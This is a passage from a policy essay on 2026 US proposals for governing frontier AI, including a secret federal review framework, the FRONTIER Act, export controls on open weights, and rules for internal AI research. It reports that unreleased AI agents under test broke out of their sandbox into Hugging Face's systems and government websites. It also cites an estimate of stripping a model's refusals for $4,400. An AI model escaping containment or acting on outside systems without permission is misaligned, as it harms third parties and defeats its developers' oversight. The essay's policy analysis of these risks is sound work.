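The framework would also limit employees' access during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took "employees" to mean the company's own staff. If so, the rule would reduce the danger from unreleased models that companies use internally, a danger many earlier proposals ignored. It could also prevent the company's safety researchers from using the finished model for up to a month, just when their tests would be most informative.

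The framework excludes open models and includes an assurance that nothing in it restricts them after release. For a university, this works better than most research exemptions, because a laboratory that publishes its weights doesn't have to prove that it is a university or that its purpose is scientific. But the assurance doesn't cover what officials might ask for before a release. Officials also told the companies that they were considering whether to add open-weight models, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* the next day.

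There is a reasonable case for including open-weight models in the review. Published weights are permanent, so a review before release is more useful for an open model than for a closed one. The current exclusion also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that, as Nolan noted, worry Washington most, though a voluntary American review would probably not reach them anyway.

### What outsiders cannot check

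Because the framework is secret, its exemption for open models is less dependable than one in a statute. Suppose a university consortium plans to publish a large model next spring. The model appears to be exempt today, but officials could change the framework before then without public notice, and the consortium might find out only from another leak.

A small company with a closed model has a more immediate problem, because it can't tell whether its model is "state-of-the-art". The order lets it ask the government, but the company has not read the criteria. According to Nolan, companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to. Some feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that the government had reviewed. Others thought exclusion would help developers who are trying to catch up, since they would face fewer regulatory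 obstacles. Both effects are plausible, but there is little evidence for either yet.

Academics also lose the chance to correct mistakes. When the EU's AI Office proposed a low threshold for general-purpose models, people could work out that it would cover academic projects, and the Commission later raised the threshold. Nobody outside the process can check the US framework in this way. Computer security researchers, for example, can't judge whether the NSA's benchmark measures skills that matter in real attacks or whether the cut-off is sensible.

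Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that foreign allies also did not know whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. Academic testers face the same uncertainty. If trusted partners are mostly companies and operators of critical infrastructure, university groups will see new models only after those partners do.

### The argument over publication

Mitchell reported two defences of the secrecy: national security, and the fact that the document was still evolving.

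The security argument for keeping the benchmark secret is strong, because a published test would show attackers which weaknesses the government looks for and let developers train their models on the answers. The argument is much weaker for the definitions, the timetable and the rules for choosing partners. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that "there is no good reason to hide how the program works," though he accepted that officials might have good reasons to classify the benchmark.

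The second defence is unconvincing because governments often publish documents they expect to revise, such as US interim final rules and the drafts of the EU's code of practice. If the framework is likely to change, outside criticism would be most useful now.

People who disagree about how much regulation AI needs objected to the framework's secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group and the Center for Democracy & Technology led a letter from more than 25 groups on the left and right asking the White House to publish the framework. The letter argued that secrecy favours the biggest laboratories. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a public-records request,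 arguing that the agencies carrying out the framework have no executive privilege, the president's right to keep some advice confidential.

None of this had worked by the autumn. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unreleased. It remained so on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers.

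### Is voluntary review a licence?

Conner's title also describes the framework as a licensing system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes AI regulation, had already called it a "de facto licensing regime" in August and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything the Biden administration had done.

Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for developing or publishing AI models. But that clause limits only its own section, and the government has other powers. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). That restriction has since ended, but companies will remember it. Industry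 executives told the *Wall Street Journal* that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards. OpenAI delayed its latest models while officials finished the framework.

The review is legally voluntary, but in practice it is hard for the few companies with the strongest closed models to refuse. Universities can publish a model without asking anyone's permission.

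The distinction also matters for consultation, because US courts have sometimes treated guidance as a rule, subject to notice and comment, when it was binding in practice. A company could make that argument against the framework, but it would have to overcome the exception for military and foreign affairs and sue the officials whose goodwill it needs for its next release, so a test case seems unlikely.

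### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would put it in the Commerce Department. The bill began as part of a broader discussion draft that its sponsors circulated for feedback in June 2026, according to LawAI, a legal research group. They introduced the narrower bill in July.

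The bill sets three tiers of developer, each with the duties of the tier below plus its own:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report for each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Published safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
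| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside evaluator |

The definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) include no exemption for universities or research, and neither does the official overview, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). However, the bill's thresholds would exclude most of what such an exemption would cover. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill was aimed at a "handful of companies", not start-ups.

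The university in the comparison of state laws has a $120 million model that exceeds the compute threshold. Unlike California's law, the FRONTIER Act would keep the university in the lowest tier regardless of its revenue, unless it spent $1 billion on AI in three years. It would still have to publish a transparency report and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. New York's exemption for academic research would not remove these obligations, because a state can't excuse anyone from a federal duty.

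The bill sensibly does not count giving a model to outsiders as deployment if the main purpose is to let them develop or evaluate it. The university could therefore send its model's weights to another laboratory for testing before writing a report, but posting them for anyone to use would count as deployment.

Groups that fine-tune somebody else's frontier model are in a less certain position, as they are in California, because the bill counts the original training run and does not clearly exempt a group with a tiny share of the total. Academics could raise this in the rulemaking, which is where the bill differs most from the White House framework. Commerce would have to use notice and comment for every regulation, including three due within 180 days of enactment:

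1. minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks
2. the licensing of outside evaluators
3. criteria for when a change to a model is substantial enough to require a new report

The deadline is tight. A 60-day comment period would leave officials about four months to write the proposals, read the replies and answer them.

Commerce could also raise the compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it. This limit protects small laboratories from being covered later. It also looks like a mistake given Anthropic's figures for its 2026 models, because only Congress could extend the definition to capable models below the threshold.

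University evaluators might find work under the bill, because licensed evaluators may subcontract specialised parts of an assessment. However, subcontractors must meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as licensed evaluators, and licence applicants must show that they are independent of the AI industry. A university laboratory that relies on an AI company for grants or free computing might not qualify. Licensed evaluators would be immune from most lawsuits over disasters caused by models they had assessed, but researchers who test a model on their own initiative would get no safe harbour. These researchers could report serious incidents to Commerce confidentially, but officials would only have to review reports from developers.

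The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless renewed. By default an order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone acting with them. An academic who had independently downloaded and modified the weights would probably not be bound.

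The bill has moved slowly and was still before Congress in late October. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. Suhas Subramanyam, another co-sponsor, wanted a committee vote in September and new wording on containing models, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On 16 September, Trahan and Don Beyer led members of both parties in pressing House leaders to act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*).

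### Anthropic's draft bill

By then Anthropic had been circulating a bill of its own among legislators. It was confidential until Politico published it on 16 October.

Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would require outside evaluators to check companies' models and would override state laws on frontier AI, such as California's and New York's, but it differs in how much the government could do afterwards. Evaluators would register with Commerce and certify themselves. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), to block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The court would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluators.

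Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, pointed out that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe under Anthropic's draft. That would remove academics' most useful opportunities to comment. The FRONTIER Act would let them argue in a public docket about how to test a model or who is qualified to do it, whereas under Anthropic's draft Congress would already have settled these questions, mostly by leaving them to the evaluators and the companies that pay them.

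Self-certification would help universities in one way, because a small laboratory could start evaluating models without first getting a license. But Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price, and a careful academic group would struggle in that market.

The draft is also a retreat from the policy proposals Anthropic (2026) published in June. Anthropic recommended standards for evaluators, public or pooled funding to keep them independent, and a yearly review of which developers the law covers, with input from academia and civil society. The proposals would have applied only to developers that used more than 10^25 operations and had over $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, so the university with the $120 million model would have had no duties. Neither Hashim nor Stanciuc mentions a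 research exemption in the leaked draft.

Hashim was otherwise harsh about the draft, but thought it handled company security, failures to contain a model and the risks of automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's fear of arbitrary treatment is understandable after the June restrictions, and a court hearing is a real protection against it. The FRONTIER Act would also provide court review, but only after an order had taken effect.

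Within days of the leak, Anthropic told legislators that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. It suggested that later policy proposals would deal with some of the other criticisms.

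## US proposals to restrict the publication of model weights

During 2026, US officials and legislators also considered restricting open-weight models directly, especially the Chinese ones that many American companies had begun to use. The government usually uses export controls to keep technology from foreign rivals, but export control law exempts most of what people publish.

### What export control law leaves out

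Export controls restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders (Cremean, 2026). An engineer who emails a controlled chip design to a colleague in Paris has exported it. Showing the design to a French colleague in Boston can also count, because US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". This rule matters to universities because many of their researchers come from abroad.

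The Commerce Department's export regulations have two exclusions that keep most academic work out of their reach:

- Published information is technology or software that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example in a library or on an open website.
- Fundamental research is work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. The exclusion covers what they intend to publish, provided they have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or national security reasons.

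The fundamental research exclusion lets foreign students work on a language model that a university group is training and plans to release. Once the group posts the weights, they count as published information, and anyone in the world may download them. If a corporate sponsor can veto publication, the group may lose the fundamental research exclusion and would then have to check whether the technology needs a licence, although much technology does not.

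The exclusions work less well for safety research because they don't cover results that nobody intends to publish. A tester who finds that a model gives dangerous biological advice has good reason to keep the details private. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) warned in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that regulations meant to stop the spread of bioweapons may be increasing the risk.

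Commerce could also narrow the exclusions. It already controls some published encryption software and certain files for making guns on computer-controlled machines. The Export Control Reform Act exempts it from the usual notice-and-comment requirement, so it could add some model weights to these exceptions without first consulting the public.

### Two earlier rules

Officials first considered using computing power as the basis for controlling models, according to CEPA's *Curbing Code*. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls, proposed that developers report every quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. It also sought reports on very large computing clusters. The bureau put the proposal through notice and comment, with 30 days for responses.

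Biden's executive order had placed its reporting duties on companies, but the proposal applied to US organisations generally, so it could have covered a university. Almost no university would have had anything to report, though. Even Evo 2 was far below the threshold for models, and the threshold for computing clusters was 10^20 operations a second, which would take tens of thousands of leading AI chips. A university that did have to report could still have published its model. The bureau never issued a final rule, and the revocation of Biden's order removed the reason for one.

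The second rule did restrict weights, but only closed ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) was an interim final rule, so the bureau asked for comments after issuing it. A company would have needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations to any other country. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* sets out how the rule treated open models:

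1. It did not control open-weight models at all.
2. It covered a closed model built from an open one only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the total, whichever was higher.
3. It released a closed model from control if an open model had caught up with it. The test was whether matching the best open model would take more training compute than the closed model had used.

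The university group that fine-tuned a 1-trillion-parameter model used 6 × 10^21 operations. The limit in the second provision was more than 4,000 times as high, so the provision would not have covered the group even if it had kept the result private.

The third provision raised the threshold as open models improved. If it took 3 × 10^26 operations to match the best open model, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no licence, even though that is twice the basic threshold. The provision followed the same logic as NTIA's marginal risk test, and it meant that a Chinese laboratory could have loosened American controls by publishing a better open model.

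The rule would have changed nothing for most universities. The most likely exception was a group testing a company's closed model with partners abroad, because it would have needed a licence to send them the weights. The essay *The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes that the rule left most open-source development outside the export control system.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May, according to Hogan Lovells. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, still filed a comment on 15 May with detailed suggestions for strengthening the framework (FDD 2025). In mid-2026 the bureau was still planning the formal rescission for the end of the fiscal year, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls*.

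### The letter of July 2026

By 2026 the best-known open models were Chinese. In July the release of Kimi K3, which came close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, alarmed many people in Silicon Valley. Reports soon followed that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026), the Commerce Department had already considered blocking access to them in 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction foreign developers that stole from American companies through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

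On 24 July, four days after the reports, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked the US government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give startups and researchers more computing power, datasets and evaluation tools. They argued that open weights let universities build on advanced models without training their own, and let many researchers look for faults. They also admitted that developers cannot control weights after release, and that modified copies are hard to trace.

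AI News' *Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, others back open-weight AI* pointed out that the signatories were not responding to a specific bill or rule. They could therefore defend open models in general terms without saying which limits they would accept. Many also had a commercial interest. Nvidia, which sells chips, and Dell, which sells servers, benefit when more organisations run their own models. None of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

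Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, signed the letter over the following weekend. OpenAI's signature was surprising because Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported two days before the letter that OpenAI and Anthropic shared a position that researchers, startups and advocates of open models opposed. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, thought Google and OpenAI had reconsidered because coverage focused on their absence. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed.

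In a statement on 27 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone make a virus quickly, while a vaccine would take years.

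Amodei's objection is reasonable, though the signatories were more cautious than he implied. They wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. Amodei wanted mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and spoke favourably of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as academic ones. This would have little effect on most university laboratories. A group with a small but dangerous biological model might still need to have it tested, depending on how officials defined capability.

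White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Masnick objected mainly to Anthropic's position on distillation, arguing that learning from another model's answers is not theft. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* criticized the letter from the other side. It agreed that a ban was a terrible idea but argued that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. This is a better objection than the charge of self-interest, because someone can oppose a ban and still support some safety duties.

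### What researchers and civil society said

The final list of signatories includes a few non-profits, among them Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and EleutherAI, but no universities. The case for academic research therefore came mostly from companies that use open models or sell services for them.

In June, when Commerce restricted foreign access to Anthropic's closed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, security researchers signed a letter asking it to lift the controls. Many said they used other models, including open-source ones, every day to audit software and test defences. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, they named the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 as having comparable abilities. Their statements are evidence that a ban on Chinese models could take away tools that defenders already rely on.

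An article in Lawfare said both sides were arguing in absolutes and called for the risks of open models to be examined component by component. In November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The form of a ban matters to academics because a law against publishing American weights would stop them from sharing their own models, while a law against using Chinese weights would take away models they study and adapt.

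An article in Just Security warned that shutting down American open-weight development would push users towards Chinese models. Its examples of such users included universities and public-interest institutes, many of which can neither train a frontier model nor afford to depend on a closed one. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* stressed that American universities rely on researchers from abroad and on projects with contributors in several countries.

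The *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (March 2024) made a broader case for open models. It described how they help journalists and researchers check whether AI harms particular demographic groups, and help regulators enforce civil rights and privacy laws. The companies' 2026 letter has much more about competition and American leadership. Civil society groups do not seem to have written a comparable joint letter in 2026.

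As of early December 2026, no federal agency appears to have opened a formal consultation on restricting open weights. NTIA consulted the public in 2024 and found too little evidence to justify restrictions, but officials did not consult again as models became more capable. The administration's voluntary review framework currently excludes open models, which somewhat reassures publishers but gives them no docket in which to comment.

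### The House chairs' report

On 20 November the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation. They had obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also held closed-door roundtables with agencies, industry and academic researchers. Academics could give evidence at these roundtables, but others could not read it and respond.

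The chairs compared Chinese models to equipment from Huawei, which American networks bought because it was cheap and later had to replace at great public expense. DoorDash, which also signed the July letter, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It estimated that replacing one of them, which is embedded in a larger system, could take six months, but said it could move most other uses almost immediately (Bot Mutiny, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026). The Huawei comparison therefore looks too strong for much of DoorDash's use. The chairs also acknowledged that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026).

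The chairs' evidence on cyberattacks is more worrying. An American developer had reported that the newest open model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Bot Mutiny's summary gives an estimate of $4,400 for modifying Zhipu's model so that it refused only 3 to 6 per cent of harmful requests, down from about 95 per cent. They also described breaches at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model. Such a case shows that criminals use open models, but measuring marginal risk also requires knowing what they could have done with other tools.

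The chairs recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process for the ban on federal use, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*. They also wanted an American programme to build open models and a standard for recording where a model came from. They did not propose to stop Americans from publishing weights.

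This could still affect universities that do research under federal contracts. If a laboratory had a contract to compare the security of code written by American and Chinese models, a ban on using Chinese models would stop the comparison unless the laboratory obtained a waiver, even though the chairs also wanted systematic evaluation of these models. An explicit exception for testing on isolated computers would solve the problem without putting Chinese models into government systems. Academics would find the record of origins easier to accept, because they usually name the original model anyway when they publish a fine-tuned one.

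Congress was also considering a milder approach. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, emphasising their benefits across industries, including lower costs (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). Its argument, like the July letter's, was mainly commercial.

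### Where controls could still work

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can work only at the right "chokepoints". Under the June restriction, Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, but it could switch its models off for everyone because it ran them on its own service. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, could not switch off copies of K3 on other people's computers.

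An American export rule cannot stop a company in Beijing from publishing its own model. The US government would have to use other measures to restrict access to that model, and each would affect research differently.

| Point of control | What it could limit | Main risk to open research |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Training of future Chinese models | Fewer chips for some foreign partners |
| Accounts on closed models | Distillation on a large scale | Penalties for testers who evade account bans |
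| Release by a US developer | First publication of dangerous weights | Delayed or forbidden publication |
| Websites and cloud services that host models | Easy access to published models | Loss of models that earlier studies used |
| Business or government use | Dependence on Chinese models | Loss of models for contract research |

Amodei favours the first two, plus testing before release. Chip controls interfere least with publication because they restrict equipment rather than the sharing of results. But they take effect slowly and do not affect weights already in circulation.

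Rules on distillation need more careful drafting. The House chairs accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect outputs from American models. Masnick argues that distillation is a form of learning, but this does not address the alleged fraud. Researchers also distil models, however, and some independent testers have opened new accounts after companies banned them. A rule against evading account limits could penalize those testers, while a rule aimed at industrial-scale copying would probably not affect them.

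Controls on hosts would accomplish more than the simplest version of Khawam's argument suggests. The largest open models need expensive computers, so many people run them through cloud services, which could check their customers. These checks might stop a careless criminal, but not a foreign state or anyone with enough hardware. Controls on hosts could do more harm to researchers, who might lose access to the exact model used in a published experiment. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) favours focusing on firms that provide access to models, but also supports keeping open models widely available for defence. Requiring hosts to respond to evidence of misuse would fit both aims better than requiring them to remove every Chinese model.

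Another article in Just Security warned that export controls on open models would require developers to check users' identities before every download, and argued for judging models individually instead. Such checks would effectively end open publication. Individual review would be slower than a blanket rule but would leave harmless academic models unrestricted. If an American model is dangerous, a control could prevent every copy only if it applied before release.

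### Licensing publication and the First Amendment

A government might restrict model weights before release by requiring a licence to publish them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should have First Amendment protections either way.

The closest precedents come from academics who challenged US export controls on encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code online. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled for Bernstein that source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint (a restriction imposed before publication). The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed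 its rules before a new decision. In 2000 another appeals court agreed with Junger that the First Amendment protects source code, but said the government may have reasons to regulate what code does.

Model weights are harder to classify as speech than source code, which programmers read to understand one another's ideas. Nobody can read a trillion parameters that way, but researchers do study weights with interpretability tools and publish them so that others can check their results. A court could plausibly treat publishing weights as speech and still allow a narrow rule aimed at a model's dangerous functions.

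The Supreme Court described the classic safeguards for prior restraint in a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor had to decide quickly and go to court to justify a ban, and the court had to rule promptly. Under these safeguards, if a law gave officials 30 days to review a university's request to publish a biological model, they would have to approve it or ask a judge to block it within that time. If they did neither, the university could publish.

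A short hold for testing is justified because a wrongly blocked model can be released later, but a wrongly published one can't be recalled. A longer hold is perhaps justified if a judge sees evidence of serious danger. An open-ended delay is not, since it could prevent a doctoral student from publishing first and other researchers from checking the work. The White House framework sets the same 30-day limit for closed models. But a deadline would work only if the government had enough testers to meet it. Otherwise, officials might seek court orders to block models they had barely examined.

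These procedural safeguards would be valuable even if courts decided that weights are not speech. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), Commerce imposed the June restriction on Anthropic by letter and lifted it nearly three weeks later, after the company agreed to more safeguards. Anthropic could negotiate directly with senior officials. A university laboratory would be in a much weaker position, so a fixed deadline and review by a judge would help it more.

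The First Amendment would protect researchers less against other kinds of restriction. A ban on downloading Chinese weights might be open to challenge, because Americans have some right to receive publications from abroad. But chip controls do not stop anyone from publishing, and the government has more freedom to choose which software its own contractors use.

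## Proposals to regulate AI research and internal testing

Controls on publishing a model's weights cannot prevent harm the model causes earlier, while its developer is still testing it. Most AI laws, including the EU's AI Act, largely do not regulate this period. That makes sense as long as a model that outsiders cannot use is unlikely to harm them.

This assumption became harder to believe in autumn 2026, after AI companies disclosed that models under test had acted on outside websites and computer systems without permission. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier 2026) lists attacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies had not released the models involved, so a law that applies only from release would not have covered the tests. MacCarthy and Beier also cite a report that companies were investigating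 tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments had gone wrong. Many of these incidents may have been harmless, but their number suggests that the known attacks were not isolated accidents. By November, the House of Commons committee that reported on AI safety had listed weak control over internal training as a gap in British law.

### What the proposals would require

MacCarthy and Beier note that developers cannot yet ensure that a model will behave as intended, or build a sandbox (a sealed-off computer system for tests) that is certain to hold a capable model that tries to leave. They think OpenAI's researchers should have used better controls, which might have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But because no control is perfect, MacCarthy and Beier also see a case for postponing dangerous experiments until controls improve. However, a company that postpones its experiments alone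 may lose to rivals that continue theirs.

MacCarthy and Beier want regulation as well as better laboratory practice because a rule that binds every company removes much of the competitive disadvantage of waiting, though it would not bind foreign rivals. They propose that policymakers oversee a process to develop scientifically based protocols for AI research. The duties would fall on AI companies, and the protocols would presumably address the failures they criticise, such as poor isolation and a lack of monitoring. If officials only oversee the process, academics might be able to comment on successive drafts, as they did for the EU's code of practice.

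In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, wants safeguards for "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors" as well as for public releases. If a company used an unreleased model to write its software or run its servers, a research protocol might not apply because the company would not be studying the model. Toh's safeguards would apply if the use were risky.

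In the United States, academics would normally get to comment if Congress told an agency to turn either idea into binding rules, but not necessarily if the agency used guidance or grant conditions. Universities would have most to lose from grant conditions, because they depend on federal money and AI companies mostly do not.

Legal Theory Blog's *Llopis, Prastacos & Vonortas on Review Boards for AI* (2026) describes a proposal based on the institutional review boards that approve research on people and on the US regulation of new drugs. A review board usually sits inside a university and knows its researchers, while a drug regulator is outside the company and can stop its product. Drug regulation works partly because the regulator can see what a company is testing, which is much harder when the experiment runs on ordinary computers.

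Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, proposes licensing the engineers who build commercial AI products. Most academics would not need a licence unless they worked on a product. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a case for regulating large AI developers as organisations, rather than regulating their models or how those models are used. This would exempt almost every university laboratory, but it would also exempt a small group that downloads a capable model and tests it carelessly.

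### What a rule would do to a university laboratory

Suppose a review board takes two weeks to approve an experiment, and a group wants to try 20 variants, each depending on the result of the one before. The group will wait 40 weeks if every variant needs its own approval, but only two if the board approves the whole series in advance, within agreed limits. For a small laboratory, how approval is granted could matter more than how strict the safety standard is.

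A ban on dangerous experiments would also stop some research that could make experiments safer. For example, researchers have to test a sandbox with a model that tries to escape to find out whether the sandbox is secure. The protocol should therefore allow such work under stronger isolation. Universities that cannot afford the equipment might need access to a shared facility.

A clear protocol could also help academics, because US prosecutors now prioritise cases of hacking with AI. If a research group took the approved precautions and its agent still reached someone else's server, the group could show that it had acted carefully. This would reliably protect the group only if legislators made compliance with the protocol a defence.

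A lighter option is to require laboratories to provide information about their work without restricting it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which treats a lack of evidence as a possible reason to act, distinguishes process regulation from substantive regulation. A process rule might require laboratories to record their tests and report any that affected outsiders, while a substantive rule would forbid certain tests. Reporting would burden academics less and help officials learn which precautions fail, but it would not have stopped the attacks in 2026. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* argues that states should intervene before developers build potentially dangerous systems, because testing just before deployment may come too late.

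### Where to draw the line

Any of these rules would need to define which research it covers, and the most likely definitions would lead to different conclusions about the same academic experiment. Suppose a university group wants to know whether an AI agent keeps following its instructions when a computer security task becomes difficult. The group downloads an open-weight model with 1 trillion parameters, whose original training used 10^26 operations, and fine-tunes it on 1 billion tokens. It then runs 10,000 trials of about 100,000 tokens each, or another billion tokens in total. The agent could work on copies of websites on an isolated computer, or on real websites.

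The fine-tuning takes 6 × 10^21 operations. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, so the trials take

2 × 10^12 × 10^9 = 2 × 10^21 operations.

The group's total is 8 × 10^21, or 0.008 per cent of a 10^26 threshold.

| Where the law draws the line | On copies of websites | On real websites |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations of training | Exempt, unless the law adds the original training run | The same |
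| Dangerous capability, such as skill at hacking | Covered if the model is skilled enough | The same |
| Access to live outside systems | Exempt | Covered |

Training compute is easy to calculate but has little to do with what can go wrong in the trials. The group's figure is the same whether or not its agent can reach a hospital's website, and the trials don't count as training. The threshold might also miss the companies' riskiest tests, since Anthropic trained some of its leading 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

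Capability is a better guide to the danger, but the group may have to test its fine-tuned model to find out whether the law allows the test. Legislators could avoid this by letting researchers rely on published results for the original model and a short check on an isolated computer. A capability rule would still treat careful and careless versions of the experiment the same way unless it set lighter requirements for isolated work.

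Access to live systems is the criterion closest to the harm that happened in 2026, and a doctoral student can usually tell in advance whether an experiment needs it. But a simple rule requiring board approval for such access would have failed in the Hugging Face case, because the sandbox was supposed to keep the models off the open internet. The rule would have to depend on whether the isolation was adequate, not just on whether the researchers intended it. It should also distinguish between reading and acting. An agent that looks up articles for a literature review has live access, but requiring a board to approve that would waste time.

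The most sensible approach is probably to regulate research first by the model's capability and then by its access to outside systems. A group with a weak model would have no special duties. A group with a strong one could work freely in an isolated system that met a published standard, but would need approval before letting the model act on other people's systems. This would let most academic work continue, but it would not address dangers that arise without outside access, such as a model discovering how to break a widely used encryption method.

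### The request to pause cryptography research

That danger led to a dispute in December 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI, that their models were progressing unexpectedly fast on mathematics relevant to encryption. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that private talks had been going on since the summer, and that the administration asked the companies to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it.

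The *New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Reuters then reported that Anthropic had held back such work since October, Google had nearly stopped in November, and OpenAI had also paused (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*).

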